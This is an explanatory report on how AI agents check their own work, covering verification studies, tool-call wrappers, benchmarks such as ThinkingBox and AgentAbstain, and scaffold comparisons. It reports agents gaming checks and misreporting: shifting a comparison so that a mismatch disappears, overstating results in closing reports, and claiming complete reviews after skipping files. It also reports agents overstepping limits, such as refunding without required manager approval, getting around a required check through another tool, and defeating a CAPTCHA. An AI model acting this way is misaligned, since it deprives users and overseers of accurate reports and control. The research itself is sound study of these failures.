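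Comparing different frames can be valid, since one device may start later than the other. But if an agent can shift the frames until the difference disappears, a difference of zero no longer shows that the chip is right. The official test, which compared the chip's picture with the real reference, found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong and gave the run a score of zero.

In the DeepSeek Harness run, the agent also reduced its mismatch to zero, but it did so by removing the remaining defect from the chip, and the run passed every test. Although the two agents used different methods, their results looked the same from inside the run, because a comparison that had shown a difference now showed none.

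Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's checking can't make up for not having the criterion to check against. This seems right for the console, where the agent lacked the reference image. But *FeatureArc* shows that a written criterion isn't enough either. Its agents received a requirements document with acceptance criteria for every stage, and in 68.4% of stages their own checks tested all the criteria. Those stages passed the hidden tests only 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks tested only some.

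The problem was that the agents expected the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 60 stages in which the agent had started from correct code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden ones. For each stage, they looked for the source of the first expectation that the agent's code had violated. The specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. The agents had the information they needed, but misread it or overlooked a case, and their tests repeated the mistake, as in the shop's bug fix.

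### Asking the agent to look again

Telling an agent to check its work again before it finishes gives it no new evidence. openJiuwen does this automatically, with a message that asks the model to go over every requirement again. The message appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks. It led to extra testing but didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read closely. In the console task, the agent re-checked its work for seven more turns, but it used the same shifted comparison and again reported an exact match. Li and colleagues read only a few pairs and ran each task once, so such a message may still help occasionally.

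Reviewing code in a fresh context doesn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code without knowing who had written it. Each reviewer worked in a clean environment, could write and run tests, and judged 1,090 pairs of solutions, with one correct and one wrong solution to the same request in each pair. On average the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, accepted 92% of the correct solutions but also 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter and accepted 40% of the wrong solutions, but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

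Several models were more lenient towards their own code, although nothing identified it as theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions. They were also less likely to reject their own correct solutions, so they were more inclined to approve their own work rather than better at judging it. Lu and colleagues similarly found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning resembled their own.

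These reviews were harder than everyday ones because agents had already finished and submitted the wrong solutions, usually after running tests, so most of the easy errors were gone. However, a team would also want a final review at that stage.

Telling agents that their work had failed helped more. When a submission failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed. Across five models, the agents then repaired between 29% and 45% of these submissions in one round. Restarting the agent on the same code without this message brought no improvement. So in many cases the agent could fix the error but didn't know there was one.

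When Cuadron and Gupta kept sending GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 the same short message until a repair worked, the share of repaired submissions rose from about 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the short message. But this information came from tests that a user would normally not have.

### What agents claim in their reports

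People who delegate work to an agent often read only its closing report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

The study also collected 339 claims that users had challenged and that the agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Agents had rarely made up the work itself. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test that used a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. In another session,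 an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live site, but the healthy result came from the previous version, which was still running.

Agents can also overstate how much they checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents were asked to review a set of files and skipped some of them in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

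Claims that misstate what an agent did are easier to catch than errors in the work itself, because the evidence is already in the record of the run. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with that record. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had it check the report claim by claim, using a list of typical problems, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. This kind of check could stop an agent from presenting a narrow test as a broad one. But it only compares the report with the run, so an accurate account of a wrong result can still get through.

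### Training on checks of the student's own work

Training might teach agents to check their work better. A common method is distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher normally carries out the whole task, so the student sees how the teacher checks its own candidate solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's.

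Luo and colleagues changed this so that the teacher starts from the student's work:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same terminal, with the same history. It checks the candidate, repairs any errors and checks the result again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final work passes the official tests.
4. The student trains on the teacher's part of the run. Its own part serves only as context.

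The teacher, GLM-5.2, received detailed instructions on checking, which the researchers removed before training. It had to list what the task required, prefer evidence that didn't depend on the work being checked, and never take the expected result from that work. If a check failed, it had to consider whether the fault lay in the work or the check. These rules address the kind of mistake that Kimi K3 made with the console.

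The students were three Qwen3.5 models, each of which trained on about 7,500 examples. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained each model on complete runs by the teacher, covering the same tasks. They then tested the models on TerminalBench2.1 and on SWE-bench Verified, whose bug reports differ from the training tasks:

| Benchmark and student | Before training | After complete teacher runs | After teacher's checks of student's work |
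|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench2.1, 9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, 27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, 35B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The new method, which trains models on a teacher's checks, raised accuracy on TerminalBench2.1 by 10 to 17 points. It also avoided most of the accuracy loss that ordinary distillation, which trains on complete teacher runs, caused on SWE-bench Verified. The smallest model lost 2 points there with the new method, compared with 26 with ordinary distillation.

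Better checking explains only part of the gain. The trained agents improved by an average of 12.7 points on TerminalBench2.1, but 5.5 of those points came from better first candidates, even though the training covered only what happens after the first candidate. The other 7.2 points came from what the agents did afterwards, and the breakdown doesn't show whether they got better at detecting errors, repairing them or both. The trained agents turned a correct candidate into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs.

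Luo and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose candidates the teacher checks. The 9B model scored 33.3% when trained on checks of its own candidates and 29.2% when trained on checks of the teacher's. Training on checks of the two larger students' candidates gave scores in between. The direction fits their explanation, but the differences are small, and some of these scores varied by 4 or 5 points between runs.

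On tasks that all three versions could solve, the trained models took 12% to 36% fewer turns than before training but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. The total text processed still fell, slightly or substantially depending on the model, because the model reprocesses the whole history on every turn.

The method needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it offers no direct way to improve the strongest models. The teacher, GLM-5.2, also missed 46% of the errors in its own candidates on its first check. Because the researchers kept only runs that ended in success, the student's training data contained no examples in which the teacher checked the work, failed to repair it and reported the failure.

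## Checking actions on live systems, before and after they run

When a verifier rejects a piece of code, the scaffold can discard it without changing anything else. But an agent that sends money, changes a booking or deletes a file alters a live system with every attempt. A check after the action therefore has to look at what changed in the system, which may differ from the tool's reply. For actions that can't be undone, some of the checking has to happen before they run.

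### When a tool's reply is wrong

Suppose the shop asks an agent to pay a supplier's $500 invoice. The agent calls a payment tool, and the bank transfers the money, but the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, and the tool returns a timeout error. The agent can't tell this apart from a request that never reached the bank. If it simply tries again, the supplier gets $1,000.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call a tool atomic if its reply always matches what happened. They describe four ways in which real tools fall short:

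- **Timeout after dispatch:** the action runs, but the reply comes too late or not at all.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action succeeds, but a lookup straight afterwards returns old data, because the system needs time to copy the change to all its servers.
- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes happen, and the tool may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because another program has changed the record since the agent last read it.

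A success message can also be accurate but misleading. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the tool reports no error because it executed the call as written.

Some made-up numbers show what is at stake after a timeout. Out of 10,000 payments, 200 time out. In 150 of these the money has gone through, and in 50 it hasn't. If every retry works, the possible policies lead to these results:

| What the agent does after a timeout | Invoices paid twice | Invoices not paid |
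|---|---|---|
| Retries at once | 150 | 0 |
| Never retries | 0 | 50 |
| Checks the account, then retries if the payment is missing | 0 | 0 |
| Does the same, but a tenth of completed payments don't show up yet | 15 | 0 |

The error message is the same in all 200 cases, so a more capable model can do better than the first two rows only by checking the account, not by reasoning more about the message.

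### Checking before a retry

The procedure that Mansoor and colleagues propose puts a small piece of software, a wrapper, between the agent and the tool. For the payment it would work like this:

1. Someone defines the end condition in advance: exactly one payment of $500 to this supplier for this invoice.
2. The wrapper sends the payment.
3. If the reply is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and then reads the account.
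4. If the payment is there, it reports success. If the payment is missing, it tries again. If the account doesn't settle the question, it waits and looks again.

Reading the account is safe to repeat because it changes nothing, but the end condition has to be specific. A check for "a payment to this supplier" would accept last month's payment, and a check that an invoice record exists would accept a record with no amount. Software can't work out the full condition from the tool call alone, so someone has to write it for each kind of action.

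The case in the last row of the table needs a further safeguard, an idempotency key. This is a code that the wrapper attaches to the request and sends again with any retry. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't pay twice. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its details and a time window. If the software recomputes the key after the window has ended, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. Longer windows reduce this risk, but a very long one could merge two identical payments that the shop meant to make.

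They tested the wrapper in a simulator with two office tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected all four kinds of fault at three levels. The probability of a timeout after dispatch, for example, was 5%, 20% or 35%. The same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, did all the work, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method:

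| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with a duplicate action, blind retry | Runs with a duplicate action, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

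Duplicates fell in all six rows, and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of them. The paper's text describes the reduction as significant in all settings, but its table shows p-values just above 5% for the other two. The invoice rows also show that success rates can miss duplicates. With blind retries at the highest fault level, agents finished 96% of the tasks correctly but repeated an action in 76% of the runs.

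Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate run on the customer task, an agent that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, and one that checked and then retried succeeded about 72% of the time. The gap between the last two may be due to chance, but a retry does give the system another opportunity to fail.

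The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit. The researchers instructed the blind-retry agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the results don't show how often agents make this mistake without those instructions. They also invented the fault rates and wrote the end conditions by hand for only two tasks. If a lookup returns old data that doesn't include a completed action, the wrapper repeats the action, which may account for some of the remaining duplicates.

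### Grading the records an agent leaves behind

An end condition can also cover a whole task. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents that handle customer and office requests, grades them this way. In *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, Kundu (2026) describes the approach as judging agents by their records, then checking whether they can succeed twenty times in a row.

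Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an example in which a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, as the traveller would discover at check-in. To pass, the agent must record the preference on the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution.

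The benchmark contains 507 such tasks, set in a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm. As Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, another model plays the user and gives details only when the agent asks. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's records. At the end, a program compares that copy with the required records, and a single wrong, missing or extra change fails the attempt. The order of the agent's steps normally doesn't matter. In 30 tasks, a model judge also answers narrow questions about the reply, such as whether the agent warned the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

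Most failures would have been hard to spot without checking the records. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports on 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had used at least one tool that changes records, had received no explicit error from its last tool call, and had signalled in its last message that the work was complete.

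Someone who accepted every attempt with these three signs would therefore have a false-pass rate of 67%. Even if all the correct attempts showed the same signs, only 44% of the accepted work would be right. That share would be higher for the strongest models, which fail less often, but their failures may show these signs just as often.

According to the records, a field held the wrong value in 77.61% of the failures, a required change was missing in 25.36%, and the agent had made a change that nobody requested in 43.30%. These groups overlap. An end condition that checks only for the requested change would miss any unrequested ones, which is why the condition in the payment example has to specify "exactly one payment".

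Li, Ko and colleagues also gave each failed attempt one main label. On average across 14 models, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 79.9% of failures. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. So in most failures a warning had appeared during the run, even if the last reply looked normal. In another 10.3% of failures, the tool worked but the agent made the wrong change.

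### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each model attempted every task 20 times. The two Microsoft posts give enough detail to sort the 507 tasks by how often a model solved them:

| Model | Average success | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
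| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude's successes are much more concentrated on the same tasks. If Claude had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, at 58.3%, yet solved 231 tasks every time. The table uses Microsoft's counts, but the paper gives a higher rate of 20 straight successes for Kimi K3, 17.60%. That rate can't be a simple count because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks.

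Kimi K3's pattern could be better for writing code, because the model solved more tasks at least once than the other three. With a reliable verifier, the scaffold could keep retrying and discard the failures. But the benchmark restores the company's records after every attempt, which a real company usually can't do. If an agent refunds the wrong customer on its first attempt and the right one on its second, the shop has still lost money. Microsoft also considers the number of tasks solved every time to be the more relevant measure when an agent changes live records without review.

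Even 20 successes don't prove that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing it 20 times in a row.

Microsoft also used the end-state check as a reward in training Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks. The training made the model more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could do. The number of tasks it solved on every attempt rose from 38 to 107, but the number it solved at least once fell by seven.

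All of these tasks and users are artificial, and the benchmark's designers, unlike a working company, already know what the records should look like at the end. For a new request, someone has to specify the correct final records, and an agent that does this itself may misread the request. A very exact specification can also be too strict. In one attempt at a hotel task, the trained model correctly left the booking alone but failed because a tag was missing.

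### Before the action

That hotel task shows why checking afterwards isn't always enough. A traveller wanted to swap a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 booking, and company policy required a manager's approval first. Before its extra training, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room and refunded money anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. It closed the ticket and told the traveller the change was done. An end-state check catches this only after the refund has gone out.

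*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back on their own when something is wrong, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as missing information, contradictory instructions or a failed tool, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no complete pair right.

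On average, the 17 models handled 80.6% of the first versions correctly, but only 59.1% of the second versions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, the model had already received it in a tool result in 74% of the failed runs and went ahead anyway.

Sometimes the only mistake was the order of the steps. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models also weren't noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing records and in 61.8% of tasks that involved only providing information. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they had not.

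Models that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at holding back when they should. For a given model, success on one version of a pair was weakly associated with less success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

Language models created these tasks and one of them judged the replies, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample of the tasks as well designed. Half of the tasks contained a trap, far more than an agent would meet in ordinary work, so the failure rates don't carry over to daily use. They do suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the agent's caution alone. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

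A limit of that kind works however the model reasons, and companies can set several on purpose:

- **Permissions** determine which actions the scaffold will carry out. Liu and colleagues divide tools into those that look something up, those that check a condition and those that change records. A scaffold could allow the first two freely and refuse a room change unless the manager's approval is on file.
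- **A dry run** lists the changes an action would make without making them. If an agent means to delete one test account and the dry run lists 4,000 customers, the mistake is plain before any harm occurs.
- **A backup** makes it possible to restore records afterwards, provided that the agent can't delete the backup too. It doesn't bring back a sent message or a completed payment.
- **Human approval** pauses the agent until a person has agreed to the action.

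Permissions have to cover every route to the same result. In one AgentAbstain run, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. The results of a dry run can go out of date if another program changes the records before the real action runs.

### What a person's approval is worth

A person who approves an agent's requests is also a verifier, with a true-pass rate and a false-pass rate. Their overall approval rate doesn't show either one. If 20 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, one who misses half of the harmful requests approves 99%, and one who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. A company that sees a 99% approval rate can't tell whether its reviewers are alert. It could find out by slipping in requests it knows are harmful, in a setting where approval has no effect, and counting how many get approved. Developers can test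 a test suite the same way, by planting faults in the code.

METR's study of maintainers showed that even careful reviewers can be inconsistent, and they may also have very little time per request. According to Microsoft, on one day in October 2026 nine engineers merged 1,211 code changes to Copilot Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks, and agents had written most of the code. That is about 135 changes per engineer, or less than four minutes each in an eight-hour day with no other work. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, while people concentrated on the riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on the automated checks and reviewing agents to recognise which changes are risky.

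The information the reviewer sees matters at least as much. If a request reads "Update the room as the customer asked", the reviewer of the hotel booking has no reason to object. A request that shows the current booking, the planned refund and the missing approval makes the problem obvious. Without these details, the reviewer is judging the agent's description of the action, which may contain the same mistake as the action.

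### A false report about a ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays CNN's story. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

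In this case, a chatbot contributed to an assessment, and people passed it on and planned around it, so no agent acted on its own. It seems nobody checked the assessment against the underlying evidence before the report went out. Someone found the error only at the last check before the action, when the forces were already preparing to board.

The incident shows that such an error can get far in an organisation with many layers of review. It doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't know how many reports analysts prepared with chatbots or how many of those were wrong. The public hears about a near miss only if someone catches the error and talks about it. The incident also doesn't show that a better model would have avoided the mistake, or that the chatbot made the outcome more likely, since analysts misidentified cargo before chatbots existed. CNN's account rests on four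 anonymous sources.

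## The software around the model: how it returns errors and when it stops

A check can improve an agent's work only if the model receives the result while it can still act on it. Whether that happens depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the agent's commands, returns their results and ends the run. A missing time limit or an abrupt stopping rule can make an agent fail a task it could have solved. In one comparison, the choice of scaffold changed which of two leading models scored higher. Across many tasks, though, changing the scaffold usually shifts a model's success rate by only a few percentage points.

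### Which errors reach the model

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes how the scaffold selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees before each turn. Evidence can get lost at this point because most scaffolds shorten the history when it grows too long. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a scaffold called Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a notice about the shortening before the model had seen the result. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request.

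An error message can also do little to help the model that receives it. In 261 runs with the scaffold Goose, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, and 68 of them were to a file reader. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, which other models did. Qwen scored 26 out of 100 in Goose, compared with 58 to 65 in five other scaffolds. The missing tool explains only part of this gap, because in some runs Qwen accessed the files but never produced the required output.

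Such cases are exceptions. Li and colleagues, whose study supplied the game-console example, also compared ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two scaffolds, OpenHands and PI. These runs contained 192 signs of failure that the agent could have acted on. The model most often responded by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. In a sample of runs from *Harness-Bench*, agents recovered after about 90% of tool errors. Models handle most errors they can see, so failures that produce no message are a more serious problem.

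### A command that never returned

Li and colleagues describe one such failure. Kimi K3 had to move a text box to the left side of an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a script for the image editor GIMP and left out the command that closes the program. GIMP finished the script and then waited indefinitely for more input.

PI sets no default time limit on commands, and the model didn't set one either. The call never returned, so the model received nothing more, and the run ended at the task's 40-minute deadline without an output file.

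In openJiuwen, the model's first two attempts crashed, and it simplified its script in response to the errors. The third attempt hung, as in PI, but openJiuwen stopped it after 300 seconds and returned a timeout error. The model worked out that its script had no command to quit GIMP. It also found that GIMP had already saved the new image, so it checked the canvas size, background colour and text position. The run took 11 minutes and passed.

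The second run was partly lucky, since the command had done its work before it hung. The timeout error didn't show this, so the model had to check, as the payment agent in the previous section had to check the account before retrying. The failure in PI isn't evidence about Kimi K3's ability to recover, because the model never had a chance to try.

PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck in a final command that never returned. The missing limit doesn't hurt every model equally. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, and its best scores on two of three benchmarks came in PI.

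### Stuck detectors and cut-off replies

Some scaffolds detect when an agent is repeating itself. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times, which saves money on runs that are unlikely to succeed. In the study by Li and colleagues, this detector ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had kept calling the editing tool without supplying the required content.

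On a task to repair a payments program, Kimi K3 finished its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times. OpenHands' loop detector stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi K3 didn't get stuck in this loop there. Many of the other 54 runs might have failed anyway, so it is unknown how many would have passed without the detector. Li and colleagues suggest returning the faulty call as a structured error and warning the model before ending the run.

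When a model's reply is cut off at the maximum length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found the same problem in another scaffold. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.8-27B solved 78% in Claude Code and 79% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool, but only 70% in OpenCode. OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that breaks off, and 34 of its runs ended that way, of which 33 failed. Replies also broke off in 52 Claude Code runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

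To test this explanation, Liu and Han raised the length limit and reran the affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That fits the explanation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

### The rule for finishing

Stopping too late can also be wrong. During a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. When a run stops without a completion marker, openJiuwen sends the model a message telling it to continue the original task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and completed the task for full marks.

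The run that defeated a security check received the benchmark's highest reward, while the runs that handed the decision to a person got nothing. openJiuwen sent this message on only 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks in that benchmark, and this task was the only one where the message changed the result compared with both other scaffolds. Still, a rule that treats every pause as unfinished work can make an agent continue when it was right to stop. Li and colleagues recommend giving the model an explicit way to report that a step needs a person.

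The finishing rule can also distort statistics about false claims of success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and sorted the failures by type. Fourteen failed runs in OpenHands ended with the agent declaring the task done, and none did in Goose or OpenCode. They conclude that Goose stops honestly when it is stuck and that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

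This conclusion is too strong. The "declared done" group includes only failures where the record shows the agent made a formal finish call. OpenHands has a tool for this, but many scaffolds end the run when the model writes a message without a tool call. If Goose and OpenCode work that way, a run that ended with a false claim of success would be counted among those where the agent stopped without claiming completion. That group contains 35 runs from Goose and 31 from OpenCode, but only 4 from OpenHands.

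### The same models in different scaffolds

A comparison of two agents that differ in both model and scaffold can't show which of the two caused a difference in behaviour, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out. Li and colleagues therefore ran five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the coding agents of the companies that made the models, which brought the total to 66 configurations. These are the results for the two models on the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

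| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 tasks (57%) | 31 tasks (49%) | +7.94 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 tasks (41%) | 34 tasks (54%) | −12.70 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 tasks (35%) | 33 tasks (52%) | −17.46 points |
| PI | 19 tasks (30%) | 38 tasks (60%) | −30.16 points |

Someone who tested only in OpenHands would choose Claude, and someone who tested only in PI would choose GPT. Claude's lead in OpenHands comes from five tasks. A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent puts this lead at less than one standard error and Claude's deficit in PI at about 3.5. The size of the gap therefore almost certainly depends on the scaffold, but Claude may not be better in any of the four scaffolds.

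For four of the five models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best in openJiuwen on all three, by 6 to 11 points. A company's own scaffold wasn't reliably the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two benchmarks, but Codex never did so for GPT. Spending more didn't guarantee a better result. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

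Each configuration had one counted run per task, so the study doesn't measure how much the scores would vary across repeated runs. The scaffolds also differ in many ways at once, including their tools, time limits and handling of history. Individual cases show how a time limit or stuck detector can determine whether an agent passes a task, but the scores don't show how much any one part affects them. Some failures had nothing to do with checking. For example, connection errors at the model's provider interrupted 25 of Kimi K3's runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and those runs counted as failures.

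### Why the studies disagree

Other comparisons found much smaller differences. This table shows the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold in each study:

| Study | Tasks | Scaffolds | Gap for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 63 | 4 or 5 | 6 to 27 points |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench (general computer tasks) | 120 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 14 points |
| Yao, Tan and colleagues | 274 | 7 | 5 to 10 points for nine models, 39 for Qwen3.8-27B |
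| Vats and Golev | 50 | 3 | 2 and 8 points |
| Liu and Han, SWE-bench Verified | up to 445 | 3 | 2 to 9 points |

Chance accounts for part of the disagreement. Liu and Han reran the same agents unchanged, which the other studies did not do systematically. On 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out, but on a small benchmark they can leave a difference that looks meaningful. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

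Running each agent only once can give misleading results, even on a large benchmark. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons on 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been significant on its own. Over both runs, there was no significant difference.

Comparing the best of several scores with the worst also exaggerates the gap between scaffolds, because chance alone will put one of them on top. Yao, Tan and colleagues tested whether such leads persist by picking the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and trying it on others. Compared with using a single scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. The average score gives credit for partial work,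 so the scaffold seems to matter more for finishing the last details.

But chance can't easily explain why Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands. The kind of task probably matters. Terminal-Bench 4 allows eight hours per task, while Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes. A long run has more opportunities to hang, repeat itself or run out of space. The pairing of model and software matters too, and an average over many models hides its effect. OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's study, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

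Some differences come from the experiment rather than the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also had to discard early runs with internet access, because the agent had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Public leaderboards control for such differences even less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the scaffold, but the entries came from separate submissions.

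The studies also differ on cost. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as Goose for each solved task. But their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus come to only about 750 tokens per turn. Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, so Goose's total is probably incomplete. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose. The largest cost difference Liu and Han measured for one model was three- to fourfold.

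### How much a separate check adds

A separate verification step may add little if the scaffold already returns errors well. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, reports such a case from Leni, a company that tested its own business-analysis agent. The agent solved 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, while the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 80.25% with a three-line prompt. Better prompts and the surrounding scaffold accounted for 9.5 points of the 11-point difference, and the verification step accounted for the other 1.5.

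After Claude edits the workbook, a separate program recalculates every formula. A small model trained for verification then compares the new values with the request. If the small model finds a problem, Claude attempts a repair, and the small model checks again.

A step like this helps only if it repairs more wrong work than it damages correct work. With the solve rate p, the true-pass rate t and the false-pass rate f from earlier sections, the gain in the success rate is

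gain = (1 − p) × (1 − f) × r − p × (1 − t) × b

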